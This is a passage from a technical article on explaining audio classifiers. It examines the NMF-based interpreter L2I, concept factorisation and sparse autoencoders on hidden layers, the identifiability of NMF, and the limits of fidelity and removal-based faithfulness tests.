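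Parekh and colleagues plotted the relevances of all components for many test clips so that similar explanations lay close together. Explanations for the same class formed clusters, and so did those for related instruments, such as cello and violin or trumpet, trombone and saxophone. They see this as a sign that the interpreter groups sounds somewhat as people do. But they point out that the linear layer uses the same weights for every clip, which tends to make explanations for the same class similar. An interpreter could therefore produce such clusters without identifying the sounds the classifier used.

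### From the kept components to audio

L2I extracts the kept components from the recording by soft masking, using the activations from Ψ. Suppose that beep, crying and hiss have shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent in one spectrogram cell. With a relevance threshold of 0.1, L2I keeps beep and hiss, so the explanation gets 70 per cent of the cell's value. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps only beep, and the explanation gets 60 per cent. L2I then converts the result back to a waveform, so a listener can play the kept components together or one at a time.

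Since the mask divides logarithmic values, small shares become even smaller in the sound. If a cell's logarithmic value is 2, a share of 70 per cent corresponds to 48 per cent of the magnitude once the logarithm is undone, and a share of 10 per cent to only 3.5 per cent. The mask therefore nearly silences cells in which the kept components have a small share, which makes the playback cleaner than one would expect from the activations alone.

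Relevance determines only whether a component is kept, not how loud it is, so the hiss, with a relevance of 0.17, plays at its full share just like the beep. If a barely relevant component were the loudest in a clip, the listener would mostly hear that one and might mistake it for the most relevant. Listening to the components one at a time, next to their relevances, avoids this misunderstanding.

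### What happens with other layers and other weights

Six blocks allow 63 selections of hidden layers. Parekh and colleagues used at most three blocks at a time, to keep the interpreter small, and tried five selections on one fold of ESC-50. They also trained a version in which Ψ took the classifier's input instead of its hidden layers. Top-1 agreement is the share of test clips for which the interpreter and classifier rank the same class highest.

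| What Ψ takes as input | Reconstruction error | Imitation loss | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 4, 5 and 6 | 0.079 | 1.546 | 65.5% |
| Blocks 5 and 6 | 0.103 | 1.572 | 61.5% |
| Block 6 | 0.118 | 1.698 | 57.8% |
| Block 3 | 0.104 | 1.788 | 53.0% |
| Blocks 2 and 3 | 0.093 | 1.966 | 51.8% |
| The classifier's input | 0.102 | 2.384 | 34.5% |

Each row comes from a single training run and 400 test clips. The difference between three blocks and two is 16 clips, which could be partly chance. The drop to 34.5 per cent is far too large to explain by chance.

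This drop partly reflects the explanation's dependence on what the classifier has computed, but the comparison changes two things at once. Parekh and colleagues note that Ψ is much simpler than the classifier, so without the hidden layers the interpreter has both less information about the classifier and less computing power for recognising sounds. A better comparison would give Ψ the hidden layers of another network that recognises sounds well. If agreement stayed near 65 per cent, the classifier's hidden layers would have helped because they describe sound well in general.

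This is a real possibility for the ESC-50 classifier because Parekh and colleagues adapted only its final layers to the dataset, leaving the six blocks unchanged after training on AudioSet. Any other ESC-50 classifier built on the same blocks would give Ψ the same input, and the interpreters would differ only through the imitation term. For SONYC-UST and OpenMIC, they adapted all the layers, which ties Ψ's input more closely to the particular classifier.

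The classifier's blocks run in sequence, and its final layers compute the decision from block 6 alone. Block 6 therefore contains everything needed to copy the classifier perfectly, but an interpreter given only this block agreed with the classifier on 57.8 per cent of the clips. The shortfall must come from the interpreter itself, probably in large part because it has to predict the decision from a table of activations that also reproduces the spectrogram.

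Adding blocks 4 and 5 makes that easier. Earlier blocks retain more detail of the sound, so the reconstruction error falls by a third. Agreement also rises. But any information in these blocks that is missing from block 6 had no influence on the decision, so part of the interpreter's higher agreement may come from information that the classifier had already discarded.

Choosing the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ involves a more direct trade-off between describing the sound and describing the classifier. For SONYC-UST, Parekh and colleagues measure agreement with the classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over classes, using the classifier's output in place of the true labels. A perfect copy of the classifier would score 1. With a reconstruction weight of 1, agreement was 0.921 and the reconstruction error was 0.045. At the chosen weight of 10, agreement was 0.900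 and the error was 0.028. Raising the weight to 100 lowered agreement to 0.612 and reduced the error only to 0.027.

Going from 1 to 10 therefore described the sound much better with only a small loss of agreement, while going further barely improved the description and lowered agreement a lot. The sparsity weight mattered less. Making it ten times larger raised the error to 0.048 and lowered agreement to 0.879, while making it ten times smaller left the error unchanged and gave an agreement of 0.876. These are also single runs on test data, so the small differences are not very reliable.

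The best weight depends on what the interpreter is for. Parekh and colleagues chose one that reduces agreement with the classifier somewhat but makes the activations fit the recording better. A lower weight would suit someone who only wants to imitate the classifier's output. The interpreter would match that output more closely, but the interpreter's components would describe the clip less reliably.

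### Factorising the hidden layers instead

L2I learns its dictionary from recordings before the classifier is involved, so it can only express reasons that are sounds. Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier*, object that this works only if unsupervised separation can extract the reason for a decision from the input. A chord progression or an accompaniment style is a relation between notes, and no spectrum in a dictionary corresponds to it. Their method factorises the classifier's hidden activations instead.

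The method comes from image recognition. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, cut a trained network in two after its last feature maps. Every position in those maps has a list of values, one for each map. They stack these lists from many images into a table $V$ and factorise it:

$$V = SP + U$$

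Each row of $P$ is a concept, meaning a pattern of feature maps that tend to be active together. $S$ gives the strength of each concept at each position, and $U$ is the residual of the factorisation. NMF can be used here because Ψ, like many networks, sets negative activations to zero.

No second network has to imitate the classifier. Zhang and colleagues put $SP$ back in place of $V$ and let the classifier's own remaining layers finish the computation. If these consist only of an average over positions and a linear layer, the score for a class splits into exact parts:

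$$\text{score} = \bar S P w + \bar U w + b$$

where the bars denote averages over positions, and $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's own weights and constant for the class. $\bar S P w$ is the sum of the concepts' contributions, and $\bar U w$ gives the part of the score that they fail to explain. In L2I, by contrast, the weights belong to Θ, and there is no comparable remainder to say how much of the classifier's reasoning is missing.

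This closeness depends on how good the factorisation is. With 30 or more concepts, the reassembled networks were 2 to 5 per cent less accurate than the originals. Principal component analysis reproduced the predictions slightly better than NMF, but people found its concepts much harder to recognise. In an experiment, 157 participants saw pictures with one part highlighted and had to say which of five concepts that part belonged to. In three settings, they were right 63 to 81 per cent of the time with NMF and 38 to 57 per cent with principal components. NMF was clearly better than clustering in only one of the three. Participants' confidence differed much less than their accuracy, so they often didn't notice when they had misunderstood a concept.

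In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) use such concepts to explain why a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow. A method that could only cut objects out of the picture would have shown the astronaut's trousers, but not that the network had treated them as ski pants.

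CRAFT learns its concepts from the activations of random crops of images. For a new image, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes, it keeps the concepts fixed and computes their non-negative strengths $u$ from the hidden activations $g(x)$:

$$\min_{u \ge 0} \; \tfrac12 \lVert g(x) - uW^\top \rVert^2$$

Here $W$ holds concepts instead of spectra. The calculation is the same as finding $H$ for a known dictionary, except that it is applied to the network's activity. It does not have to map that activity to the spectra of sounds, as L2I would with Ψ, so it avoids the errors that Ψ would add to the explanation.

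### What becomes audible, and what doesn't

Foscarin and colleagues tried the approach on a network that identifies the composer of a piano piece from a piano roll, a table that records which keys are down at each moment. The network was right 93 per cent of the time for 13 composers. The researchers factorised the activations in its penultimate layer, either as a two-dimensional table with NMF or as a three- or four-dimensional table with a version of NMF made for those. The choice made no clear difference to how well the result reproduced the network's decisions. When the network chose between two composers, three to five concepts were enough to reproduce its decisions as well as the method could.

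One concept that counted as evidence for Chopin and against Bach consisted of fast runs in thirds, sixths or octaves, in parallel or broken up, in the upper register. L2I's components could hardly represent this, because the same notes in a different order would have much the same spectra.

But a concept of this kind has no sound. It is a pattern of activity across feature maps, which an inverse Fourier transform cannot turn into audio. Foscarin and colleagues therefore play the five excerpts in which the concept is strongest and the five in which it is weakest, and mark its position on the piano roll. The listener has to work out what the excerpts have in common. For the house monitor, these could be five clips of beeping in a closed room with a refrigerator humming, and the owner would have to guess which of these features the concept stands for. L2I instead plays the owner's own recording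 with most of the other sounds removed.

Foscarin and colleagues also found concepts that seemed to merge two musical ideas, pairs of concepts that described the same idea, and some concepts they could not interpret musically. L2I's dictionaries have similar faults, but a listener can at least hear that a component contains both a beep and a cry. Parekh and colleagues argue that unsupervised factorisation of hidden layers struggles to learn meaningful concepts.

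Recent work on audio networks has mostly replaced NMF with sparse autoencoders. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) presents the two as variants of one idea, since both write the activations as a combination of entries in a dictionary. NMF forbids negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder limits how many entries can be active at once. It is a small network that computes

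$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $h$ is a list of hidden activations, $\hat h$ its reconstruction, and $\sigma$ in the common versions sets all but the largest values to zero. The entries of $z$ are its features, and there are usually several times as many of them as values in $h$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ may contain negative numbers, so features can cancel each other out, and the argument that favours parts in NMF no longer applies. In return, the method also works on layers with negative activations, which are common in newer networks.

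In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper, a speech recogniser, and HuBERT, a network that learns from unlabelled speech. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. To find out what a feature stands for, they listened to the clips that activated it most, averaged the mel spectrograms of those moments, and had a captioning program describe them. A language model then combined the captions into a label.

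One of the labels was "ringing alarms", which did not appear in the data's annotations. The procedure can also mislabel a feature. It gave the label "a man is speaking" to a feature that responded to the syllable "ba", because the captioning program had learned mainly from music and environmental sounds. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026), which applies sparse features to a music search system, checks for this kind of error directly by comparing the features chosen for a tag with those active in recordings with that tag.

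Another weakness is that a second training run can give different features. Aparin and colleagues report that more than half of the features recurred when they retrained from different random starting values. For HuBERT, their figures support this only in the later layers, where 70 per cent recurred in layer 10 and 51 per cent in layer 12, compared with 7 per cent in layer 1.

The strongest argument for working on hidden activations is that researchers can change them and see how the network's behaviour changes. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. By shifting 100 features, Aparin and colleagues reduced the rate of these errors from 37 to 11 per cent, while the share of wrong words in real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent. When they made the shift three times as strong, Whisper got almost every word wrong. But features and concepts don't match one to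 one. To make a classifier fail to recognise the spoken letter "A", they had to delete 1,152 features, nearly a fifth of the total.

L2I also lets a researcher test an explanation without altering the classifier's internals, by removing a component from the recording and running the classifier on the edited clip.

Other work in this line studies networks that generate sound or compress it (codecs). *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to the music generator MusicGen, and *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to codecs. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* uses a simpler method for classifiers. It tests whether the 32 units in a network's last hidden layer correspond to concepts that can be expressed in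 words, and finds that several do. It argues that explanations in terms of the input reveal little about what hidden units encode.

L2I needs a separate dictionary of spectra because a classifier outputs a list of probabilities and has no component that can turn its hidden activations back into sound. Generators and codecs have such a component. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses audio autoencoders, which compress a sound into a short code and use a decoder to turn the code back into sound, so a researcher can change a feature in the code and hear the result.

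## What the mathematics of factorisation does and does not guarantee

L2I plays a component as if it were a sound that someone in the room could have heard. The factorisation doesn't guarantee that it is one, because it only requires $WH$ to approximate the spectrogram, and many different dictionaries may do that equally well. Treating a component as a real sound source requires assuming that the recordings are sums of sounds with fixed spectra, and that no other dictionary of the same size reproduces them.

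Mathematicians call the second property identifiability. In *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) assume that some true $W$ and $H$ generated the data. The factorisation is identifiable if every best solution recovers the true spectra, though possibly in a different order or at a different scale, neither of which affects the sound.

### An alarm that never sounds alone

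The invented spectra $a = (1,1,0)$ for the alarm and $b = (0,1,1)$ for the bark show how identifiability can fail. If the recordings contain the two sounds only together, in the frames $2a+b = (2,3,1)$ and $a+2b = (1,3,2)$, a program looking for two components could fit them perfectly with $a$ and $b$. It could also fit them perfectly by using the two frames as the dictionary, with each component active in one frame. Many dictionaries in between fit too, such as $(1, 1.25, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 1.25, 1)$, in which each spectrum is one sound plus a quarter of the other.

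This changes if the recordings also include a frame with only the alarm and a frame with only the bark. The alarm's frame is zero at the highest frequency, so any spectrum that contributes to it must also be zero there. If both spectra contributed, both would be zero at that frequency and could not reproduce the bark. One spectrum must therefore match the alarm by itself, and by the same argument the other must match the bark, so only $a$ and $b$ fit.

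Now suppose that every recording of the alarm comes from a room where the same fan is running. The fan sounds alone between the beeps, which is enough to determine its spectrum if the alarm has a frequency that the fan lacks. The alarm never sounds alone, so its component can contain any amount of fan noise, from none up to the level in the recordings. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) studies cases like this, in which the data determine only some of the components. A recording of the same alarm with rain instead of the fan would help, because NMF can't subtract fan noise from a component, so a component containing it would not fit the new recording.

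The sparsity penalty L2I uses when learning the dictionary can make the problem worse. With every spectrum scaled to length 1, reproducing the two mixed frames takes a total activation of 8.49 with the alarm and the bark as the dictionary, but only 7.48 with the mixtures. A light penalty therefore favours the mixtures. In general it favours spectra that resemble the recorded frames, which helps if the sounds often occur alone and otherwise does harm.

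ESC-50 is fairly favourable in this respect, because each clip has one label and many contain little besides the labelled sound. The New York street recordings are much less favourable, because traffic accompanies almost every other sound in them.

### When only one dictionary fits

A short calculation shows what any unique factorisation needs. For two components with spectra $w_1, w_2$ and activations $h_1, h_2$,

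$$w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 = (w_1 - \varepsilon w_2)\,h_1 + w_2\,(h_2 + \varepsilon h_1)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, the right-hand side subtracts a little of the second spectrum from the first and compensates by activating the second more. This gives another valid dictionary unless $w_1 - \varepsilon w_2$ is negative somewhere, which requires a frequency that the second sound has and the first lacks. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, the right-hand side adds a little of the second spectrum to the first, which gives another valid dictionary unless the first sound occurs without the second in some frame. To rule out these alternatives for every pair of sounds, each sound must have a frequency that the other lacks and must occur at some moment without the other.

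Even this is not enough. Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, gives a small geometric problem with exactly two solutions. Rewritten as a spectrogram, it has four frames and four frequencies, and each solution is a dictionary of three spectra:

| Frame | Activations of (0,1,0,1), (0,1,1,0), (2,0,1,1) | Activations of (1,0,0,1), (1,0,1,0), (0,2,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
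| (0,4,2,2) | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |
| (4,0,2,2) | 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 0 |
| (2,2,1,3) | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| (2,2,3,1) | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |

Both dictionaries satisfy the pairwise conditions and reproduce every frame perfectly. The top frame contains two sounds with the left dictionary but only one with the right. The sparsity penalty is also the same for both, so it can't be used to choose between them.

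Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, were the first to prove conditions under which the factorisation is unique and correct. They consider pictures composed of parts, each of which can take several positions. For each part in each position, there must be a pixel that only that part covers, and only in that position. The collection must also contain all combinations of positions. For recordings, this would mean that every sound has a frequency that no other sound contains and that all combinations of sounds occur. Ten sounds that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, so few collections of recordings would meet these conditions.

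They tested the theorem on 256 small pictures of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's program recovered all 16 limb positions, but several of the recovered components also contained faint traces of the torso, which is in every picture. The left arm, for example, is always in exactly one of its four positions, so adding the torso to all four left-arm components reproduces the pictures without a separate torso component. Similarly, the noise of a fan that hums through every recording can end up in the components of other sounds.

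The conditions in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited* (Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami, 2014) are less demanding. With three sounds, each frame can be drawn as a point in a triangle. A frame with only one sound lies at a corner, and a frame that lacks one of the sounds lies on an edge. The activations are "sufficiently scattered" if the smallest convex polygon around all the points contains the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and if they also meet a technical condition that excludes some borderline cases. No sound has to occur alone. Six frames are enough if there are two for each pair of sounds, with activations of 3 and 1, and each sound in a pair has the larger activation once. With activations of 2 and 1, the polygon only just contains the circle, and the technical condition fails.

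The same idea applies to the dictionary, with frequencies in place of frames. As Fu and colleagues state the theorem, if the true activations and the true spectra are both sufficiently scattered, every perfect factorisation with the right number of components recovers them.

### How far real recordings meet the conditions

Sounds come and go, so the activations have many zeros and may well be scattered enough. The spectra are less likely to be. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), both tables are unlikely to qualify in practice, because in many applications the dictionary has few zeros. An alarm tone has no energy at most frequencies, but rain, wind and engines have energy at nearly all of them.

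As a rough guide to how many zeros are needed, Fu and colleagues report that the condition almost always holds for random tables with r columns when each column has at least r − 1 zeros. For the ESC-50 dictionary, which has 100 spectra, this would mean at least 99 zeros among the 513 frequencies of each spectrum. But the zeros in the random tables were placed at random, and the zeros of real sounds tend to fall at the same frequencies. If most of the sounds in a house have little energy at the highest frequencies, zeros there don't help to tell the sounds apart.

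Real recordings rarely contain exact zeros, because the microphone adds hiss everywhere. Donoho and Stodden show that if every value in the data is positive, many different factorisations exist. Their result doesn't determine how much the factorisations differ, and the difference can be small. Suppose the spectra of the alarm and the bark were $(1,1,0.1)$ and $(0.1,1,1)$, and each sound also occurred alone. A program could then subtract at most a tenth of the bark's spectrum from the alarm's, which would change the playback only slightly.

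One remedy for dictionaries with few zeros is minimum-volume NMF, which chooses the spectra that enclose the data most tightly among all those that fit. Fu and colleagues describe a proof that it recovers the true spectra, even if they contain no zeros, provided the activations are sufficiently scattered and no spectrum is a combination of the others. This proof doesn't apply to L2I, which uses sparse NMF. Minimum-volume NMF wouldn't help with the fan either, because the spectra that most tightly enclose recordings of alarm and fan together include the fan.

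A developer can't check directly whether the condition holds, because it concerns the true spectra and activations, which nobody knows. Huang and colleagues also show that checking it is NP-complete even for a given table, so no known method is fast in every large case.

The theorems also assume that $WH$ equals the data exactly, whereas 100 components can only approximate 1,600 varied clips. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) examines the approximate case for the minimum-volume method. For L2I, the theorems are most useful as a guide to choosing clips in which each sound occurs without the others, or at least against changing backgrounds.

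### Why another start can give another dictionary

Even when only one dictionary is best, a program may not find it. Vavasis proved that finding an exact factorisation is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems with no known fast method. For a fixed number of components, some methods have running times that grow only as a power of the table's size. But the power given by Vandaele (2026) in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* grows with the square of the number of components, so such a method would be useless in practice with 100 components.

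Vandaele also proves that finding the best approximation is NP-hard even with two components, although it is easy with one. These results concern worst cases, which he constructs from problems about networks. Spectrograms may be easier, but no guarantee covers them. The usual algorithms, including Lee and Seung's updates, reach at best a point where small changes no longer reduce the error, and a much better dictionary may still exist.

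A new random start can change the dictionary for two reasons. The program may have stopped at a poorer solution, in which case the developer can run it several times and keep the dictionary with the smallest error. Or several dictionaries may fit equally well, in which case the developer cannot use the error to choose between them. In the example with the alarm and the bark, a program that starts with either the two mixtures or $a$ and $b$ as its dictionary stays there, because the fit is already perfect and the updates change nothing. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) proves that the set of equally good factorisations can be arbitrarily complicated.

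There seems to be no published measurement of how much this matters for audio dictionaries like those L2I uses. Parekh and colleagues report that agreement with the classifier varies only moderately across the five folds of ESC-50, each of which has its own dictionary. But interpreters with quite different components could agree with the classifier equally often. One could test this directly by learning dictionaries from the same recordings with, say, ten random starts, matching the spectra of each pair of dictionaries, counting how many recur, and comparing the explanations for the same clips. If one dictionary explained a clip's classification by a beep and another by a beep and a fan, the difference would come from the random start, not the classifier.

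### Logarithms of sounds don't add up

NMF requires the values of separate sounds to add up when the sounds are mixed, and even ordinary magnitudes do so only approximately. Two waves of magnitude 9 give 18 if they are in step, but they can also cancel each other out. The approximation is often good, because sounds tend to be strong in different cells of the spectrogram.

L2I factorises $\log(1+m)$ instead of the magnitude $m$, which Parekh and colleagues justify by its closer match to perceived loudness. If the alarm and the bark both have a magnitude of 9 in the same cell, each has a value of $\log(1+9) \approx 2.3$. The model adds these to get 4.6 for the mixture, which corresponds to a magnitude of 99, but the recording contains at most 18. This mismatch leads to either badly fitting activations or extra components for mixtures.

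The logarithm also makes the shape of a spectrum depend on its loudness. An alarm with magnitudes of 99 and 9 at two frequencies has logarithmic values of 4.6 and 2.3, a ratio of 2 to 1. When the same alarm is further away and a tenth as strong, the magnitudes are 9.9 and 0.9, and the logarithmic values are 2.4 and 0.64, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. One component can't fit both the near and the distant alarm, even though the sound is the same. This matters most for street recordings, where sources are at many different distances from the microphone.

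The shrinking of small shares in the playback has a further consequence when L2I divides a recording into kept and removed components. The following figures assume that the conversion back to sound undoes the logarithm. This is the natural reading of the method, because otherwise playing all the components together would not give back the recording. A component with the share $s$ of a cell then receives a magnitude of $(1+m)^s - 1$. For a cell of magnitude 99:

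| Share of the cell | Magnitude if the mask divided magnitudes | Magnitude if it divides logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.1 | 62.1 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 0.6 |

If the kept and the removed components each have a 50 per cent share of the cell, each part gets a magnitude of 9. Together they account for 18 of the original 99, and the other 81 is in neither recording. Removing a component with a 50 per cent share therefore cuts the cell's magnitude by 91 per cent, and much of what is lost may belong to another sound. If the classifier's output changes after such a removal, the loss of that other sound may be the cause.

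The effect nearly vanishes in faint cells, because $\log(1+m)$ is close to $m$ when $m$ is small. A developer could avoid it by applying the same shares to the magnitudes, so that the two parts add up to 99 again. But the shares would still come from a factorisation of logarithmic values.

### Sounds that the dictionary lacks

A sound that matches no spectrum in the dictionary, such as the slamming door, still goes to the existing components. Suppose the slam adds 3 at the middle frequency of the earlier frame $(2,3,1)$, which contains the alarm and the bark, so that the frame becomes $(2,6,1)$. The best squared-error fit using only the spectra $a$ and $b$ then has activations of 3 and 2 instead of 2 and 1. The mask gives the alarm $(2, 3.6, 0)$ and the bark $(0, 2.4, 1)$, so the alarm gains 1.6 of the slam and the bark gains 1.4.

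In this calculation the slam also raises both activations, so the alarm appears stronger than it was. L2I gets its activations from the interpreter, so they would not change in exactly this way. But training also pushes the interpreter to use existing components for unfamiliar sounds, because it rewards reproducing the whole spectrogram.

One way to avoid this is to model the unexplained sound separately. *AnomSep* (Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues, 2026) models the magnitudes as $WH + R$, where the dictionary covers the normal sounds of a place and the non-negative remainder $R$ holds what the dictionary can't reproduce. With a remainder of $(0,3,0)$, the activations in the example could stay at 2 and 1. The method is meant for detecting unusual sounds, so the remainder is the part of interest. L2I has no such remainder, and a listener gets no warning that part of an explanation came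 from a sound outside the dictionary.

### Sounds that keep changing

The components of a unique factorisation need not be real sounds. The gliding siren needs a series of components because its spectrum changes over time, which violates the assumption that each sound has a fixed spectrum. If each frame has energy in just one of 14 frequency rows, the only dictionary of 14 spectra that reproduces the siren perfectly has one spectrum for each row. The factorisation is therefore identifiable, but none of its components is a siren. If a baby then cries at one of the 14 frequencies, part of the cry is assigned to the component that the siren uses as it passes through that frequency.

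Speech has a similar problem because the voice changes continuously in pitch and timbre. Shoda and colleagues note that a small dictionary can capture the recurring spectra of musical instruments but has difficulty with voices. In the method with a remainder, part of a normal voice therefore ends up in $R$ and can set off a false alarm. AnomSep tries to prevent this by refining the separation with a neural network. Without a remainder, the poorly described part of the voice is assigned to whichever components overlap with it. When Parekh and colleagues listened to their explanations for the label "human voice", they found that some also contained other sources, although mismatched spectra are only one possible cause.

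Engineers have extended NMF to patterns that unfold over time. In convolutive NMF, a component is a short piece of spectrogram instead of a single spectrum:

$$X \approx \sum_{\tau=0}^{L-1} W_\tau \, H^{(\tau)}$$

Each component has $L$ successive spectra, one in each of the tables $W_0, \dots, W_{L-1}$, and $H^{(\tau)}$ is the table of activations shifted $\tau$ frames later. One activation starts the whole pattern, so the order of the frames now matters. A siren that always glides in the same way needs only one component, and two alarms with the same pitch but different rhythms can have different components.

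This extension makes the dictionary much larger. At L2I's frame rate, half a second is about 43 frames, so each component would have some 22,000 entries instead of 513. Each component's pattern also has a fixed speed and pitch, so a slower siren or one that starts higher would need another component. Speech rarely repeats itself so exactly. The extension also does not help separate an alarm that always sounds together with a fan, because one component containing both sounds fits the spectrogram as well as two separate components.

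### A wrong split and a wrong reason

The errors discussed so far concern how L2I divides up the sound. Even if L2I divided the sound perfectly, its explanation could still be wrong about what the classifier used.

Suppose the dictionary separates beeps from barks perfectly, because each often occurs alone for a few frames. Suppose also that every training clip with beeping contains barking, and that after pooling over time the two have the same activation in each clip. The classifier has learned to ignore the beeps and computes its alarm score as twice the activation of the bark. An interpreter with a weight of 2 on the bark reproduces this score exactly. On these clips, so does one with a weight of 2 on the beep, or of 1 on each, so the imitation term in the training loss is the same for all three. L2I may then play a clean alarm as the reason for a decision that depended entirely on the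 barking.

The weights in this example are not identifiable, as with the spectra earlier, but here the problem is at the level of whole clips. If the classifier and the interpreter are trained on the same recordings, the co-occurrence of beeping and barking that led the classifier to rely on the barking also prevents the interpreter from detecting that reliance. Better separation would not fix this and would make the false explanation more convincing. A clip of beeping without barking would reveal the error, because the classifier's score would be 0 and the interpreter's would not.

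Shoda and colleagues raise the related objection that L2I does not guarantee that the classifier would give the explanation's audio the same label as the original input.

Conversely, an explanation can be correct even when the factorisation separates the sources poorly. Suppose the alarm's component contains some of the fan's sound, and L2I identifies this component as the reason for the label "alarm". A researcher subtracts it from the recording and runs the classifier again, and the alarm's probability falls from 95 to 5 per cent. Unless the drop is a side effect of the editing, the classifier relied on something in the removed sound, even though that sound had two sources. The result doesn't show whether the beep or the fan mattered, but a recording of the same alarm with the fan switched off could help settle that.

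## Tests of agreement with the classifier and of removing sounds

Parekh and colleagues measured the fidelity of L2I by comparing the interpreter's output with the classifier's. They also tested its faithfulness by deleting the sounds named in an explanation and running the classifier again on the rest of the recording. If the classifier had relied on those sounds, its confidence in its decision should then fall.

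### How often the interpreter agrees

For ESC-50, Parekh and colleagues report top-1 agreement and two looser measures, which check whether the classifier's class is among the interpreter's top three or top five. For comparison, they trained FLINT, the earlier method that learns its own attributes, and VIBI, which also imitates a classifier but treats it as a black box.

| System | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
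|---|---|---|---|
| L2I, attention pooling | 65.7% | 81.8% | 88.2% |
| L2I, max pooling | 73.3% | 87.8% | 92.7% |
| FLINT | 73.5% | 89.1% | 93.4% |
| VIBI | 27.7% | 45.4% | 53.0% |

Random guessing among 50 classes would give a top-1 agreement of 2 per cent. VIBI does much better but still far worse than the other systems, which Parekh and colleagues attribute to its lack of access to the hidden layers. FLINT agrees with the classifier most often, but its attributes were not recognisable as sounds, so a system can agree closely with a classifier and still explain very little.

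L2I did better than the other systems on the two multi-label datasets. For the New York street recordings of SONYC-UST, the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over classes, was 0.909 for L2I with attention, 0.816 for FLINT and 0.608 for VIBI. This average leaves out one of the eight classes, because the classifier detected it in only one test recording. The measure depends on whether the interpreter gives its highest scores to the recordings in which the classifier detects the class, so 0.909 doesn't mean agreement on 91 per cent of the labels, and an interpreter could do well even if all its probabilities were too low.

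For the music in OpenMIC, Parekh and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of the interpreter's detections that the classifier shares with the share of the classifier's detections that the interpreter reproduces. They averaged it over the presence and absence of each of the 20 instruments. L2I reached 0.920, FLINT 0.907 and VIBI 0.581.

### Explaining a decision that the interpreter would not have made

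A top-1 agreement of 65.7 per cent means that the interpreter gives a different class the highest score on about a third of the ESC-50 clips. L2I still explains the classifier's class on these clips.

Suppose the classifier predicts "alarm", while the interpreter gives "dog" a probability of 60 per cent and "alarm" 25 per cent. L2I then plays the sounds that raised the interpreter's alarm score. But these sounds were not enough to make "alarm" the interpreter's top class, so they can't fully explain why the classifier predicted it. In 16 per cent of all clips the classifier's class came second or third in the interpreter's ranking, and in 12 per cent it was not among the top five. The owner of the house would not notice the disagreement from the playback. A developer could compare the two outputs and withhold the explanation when they differ, but then a third of the clips would have no explanation.

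The interpreter also seems to be poor at copying the classifier's mistakes. Parekh and colleagues found that the interpreter's top class matched the true label on 65.4 per cent of clips, almost the same as its agreement with the classifier. Both percentages include the clips that both systems got right. Agreement also includes clips on which the interpreter repeated the classifier's mistake, while accuracy also includes clips on which only the interpreter was right. Since the two percentages are nearly equal, these two groups of clips must be about the same size. Both groups come from the 17.5 per cent of clips that the classifier got wrong, so the interpreter can have repeated at most about half of the classifier's mistakes. This estimate is rough because both percentages vary by about three points between folds or training runs.

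Half is disappointingly low, because people are especially likely to want an explanation when the classifier is wrong. If the house monitor classifies the baby as an alarm and the interpreter correctly classifies the sound as a baby, the interpreter's explanation does little to explain the monitor's error.

### Deleting the sounds that the explanation names

In the removal test, Parekh and colleagues take the components whose relevance exceeds the threshold, subtract them from the spectrogram and convert the rest back to a waveform $x_2$. They define the faithfulness of the explanation for a clip $x$ as the drop in the probability of the predicted class $c$:

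$$FF_x = f(x)_c - f(x_2)_c$$

If the alarm's probability falls from 95 to 5 per cent when the beep is gone, $FF_x$ is 0.90. The value is negative if the probability rises, which can happen when the interpreter imitates the classifier badly on that clip. Because single clips can give extreme values, Parekh and colleagues report the median over the test clips. For ESC-50 it was:

| What they removed | Median drop in probability |
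|---|---|
| Components with relevance above 0.9 | 0.002 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.004 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.012 |
| Above 0.3 | 0.040 |
| Above 0.1 | 0.113 |
| Random other components, as many as above 0.1 | less than 0.0001 |

On SONYC-UST and OpenMIC, Parekh and colleagues found clearly positive medians for most classes at a threshold of 0.1, and values close to zero for random removal. They take both results as a sign that the explanations are faithful.

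However, the median drops are small. With a threshold of 0.9, L2I plays only the most relevant component and any that are nearly as relevant. Deleting these sounds lowered the classifier's probability by no more than 0.2 percentage points in half of the clips. Even with a threshold of 0.1, the drop was at most 11.3 points in half of the clips, which would often leave the classifier's decision unchanged. The median also doesn't show how many clips had a large drop.

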